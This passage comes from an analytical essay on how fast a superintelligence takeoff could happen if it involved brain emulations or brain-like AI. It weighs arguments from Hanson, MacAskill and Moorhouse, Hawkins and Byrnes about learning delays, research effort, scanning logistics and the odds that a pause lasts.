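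The best reply to Hanson is that AI can increase research effort fast enough to outweigh diminishing returns. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work. If research effort grew tenfold a year, the rate of progress would more than triple each year even under the square-root rule. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress could fit into less than a decade. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments to lag behind. Such experiments limit how much research can speed up, just as the real-time share limits how much an emulation's childhood can.

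### Hawkins on learning by moving

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins has a more basic reason to expect learning to take time. In the *Jeff Hawkins* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. Nobody is born knowing what a desk lamp is, and people learn such things mostly by moving around and handling them. Hawkins's example is getting to know a new house. A person has to walk from room to room, open the doors and look at what is on either side, because reading a description isn't enough.

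If this is right, a faster brain doesn't immediately know more. A new superintelligence would have to explore whatever it wanted to understand, and some of that exploration could go only as fast as physical movement and laboratory experiments allow. This is a serious problem for any forecast in which a machine goes from knowing nothing to mastery in an afternoon.

This objection is weaker against a takeoff that starts with a trained machine. Hawkins allows that people learn some things from books, and he thinks an intelligent machine could have a virtual body and walk through a simulated house as fast as the computer could draw the rooms. Once one copy has learned the house, every later copy knows it too. The objection is strongest for facts that nobody has discovered yet. An emulated engineer can learn from a simulation how known kinds of steel behave, but somebody has to bend a sample of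 a new alloy before the simulation can include it.

Hawkins also doubts that there will be emulations to educate. He says copying a mind into a computer won't happen in a hundred years, and perhaps not in a thousand, partly because he thinks the copy would need the entire body as well as the brain.

### Byrnes on two years or less

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that brain-like AI will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in zero to two years. That period starts before the AI can do anything impressive, so it includes the AI's early learning.

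Byrnes gets this short time from low recalcitrance. The human cortex repeats much the same circuit millions of times, and people have learned farming, science and rocketry without any change to that design. He concludes that the cortex uses a fairly simple method, which nobody has found yet. Once researchers get that method working at all, he thinks they will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years in two years. By his account, AI 2027 puts the same step at millions of person-years, and forecasts a fast takeoff only because AIs do most of the work. Byrnes's fast takeoff doesn't depend on AIs improving themselves, although he expects that they would.

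In response to the objection that training might be slow, he asks why anyone would train for a year when they could spend a few months making the training faster and then finish in weeks. Speeding up an emulation's training would be harder, because its makers may not understand what they copied.

Byrnes also has a good argument against gradual progress. Speed, copying and extra neurons could all come early and compensate for some other weakness, but progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck let the machine do impressive things while keeping it below superintelligence for years. He can't think of one. For an untaught emulation, the need to grow up is an obvious candidate. A five-year-old emulation that talked and asked questions would be astonishing, but it clearly wouldn't be a superintelligence. If brain-like AI also needed years of live company, it would have the same bottleneck,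 and his upper limit of two years would be too low.

The simple method is the weakest part of the argument. Byrnes admits that inventors rarely overlook a very profitable breakthrough for long, though he gives counterexamples such as wheels on suitcases. He also assumes that language models will never become superintelligent. They have kept improving since he wrote, and if they do become superintelligent, the short transition he describes will happen in a world that already has superintelligence.

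### If human-level AI comes first

All these arguments change if other machines reach human level before anyone emulates a human brain, which seems more likely as of late 2026. By early 2025, the best language models already outscored people with doctoral training on difficult science questions, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The most complete model of a whole animal is still of a worm, and the model can't learn. Even Byrnes, who expects language models to fall short of human level, guessed that human-level AI was probably 5 to 25 years away. In Sandberg's model, emulation had almost no chance of arriving in the first half of that period.

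Human-level AI would help, since it could do most of the thinking. Experts spent 3.5 hours per neuron correcting one sample of human cortex. At that rate, checking a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours, and AI could do nearly all of that. But technicians or robots would still have to cut a brain into about 1.2 million small blocks, then swell, stain and photograph each one. To finish in a year, they would need something like 16,000 microscopes of a faster kind than laboratories now use for this. The chemistry takes several weeks, however many machines there are, and neurons grown to test the update rules need one to three months to mature. Because scanning destroys the brain, a sensible team would also practise on mice first.

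Together, these steps would probably take at least six months after human-level AI arrives, even if nearly everything worked on the first try and somebody spent about $10 billion. They would more likely take over a year. This estimate is rough. An AI much smarter than its makers might find a shortcut, while a cautious team might insist on emulating monkeys before people, which would take longer.

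If emulations aren't driving the takeoff, a learning delay has little effect on its speed. The delay mainly affects whether emulations arrive in time to take part. Suppose the physical work takes one year. An adult copy could be ready soon afterwards, but an untaught emulation would need about six years in all. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence in a few months, both arrive too late. If that takes three years, only the adult copy can contribute. The untaught emulation could take part only if it takes more than six years.

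AI might shorten the childhood by providing better teachers and faster computers, but the world would also be changing faster. If a century of progress took ten years, a five-year education would span half a century of progress. Much of the professional training would be out of date by graduation, though language, arithmetic and getting on with other people would still be worth learning.

Emulations would have more time if governments agreed to stop improving AI once it reached human level. Some people hope that copies of trusted individuals could then help decide what to do next. Only an adult copy fits this plan directly, because an untaught emulation has no character to trust until someone has raised it. Suppose the pause would last ten years on average, with a constant risk of collapse. It would have about a 90% chance of lasting the one year needed for an adult copy, and about a 55%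 chance of lasting the six years needed for an untaught emulation. If the pause lasted one year on average, those chances would be about 37% and 0.25%.
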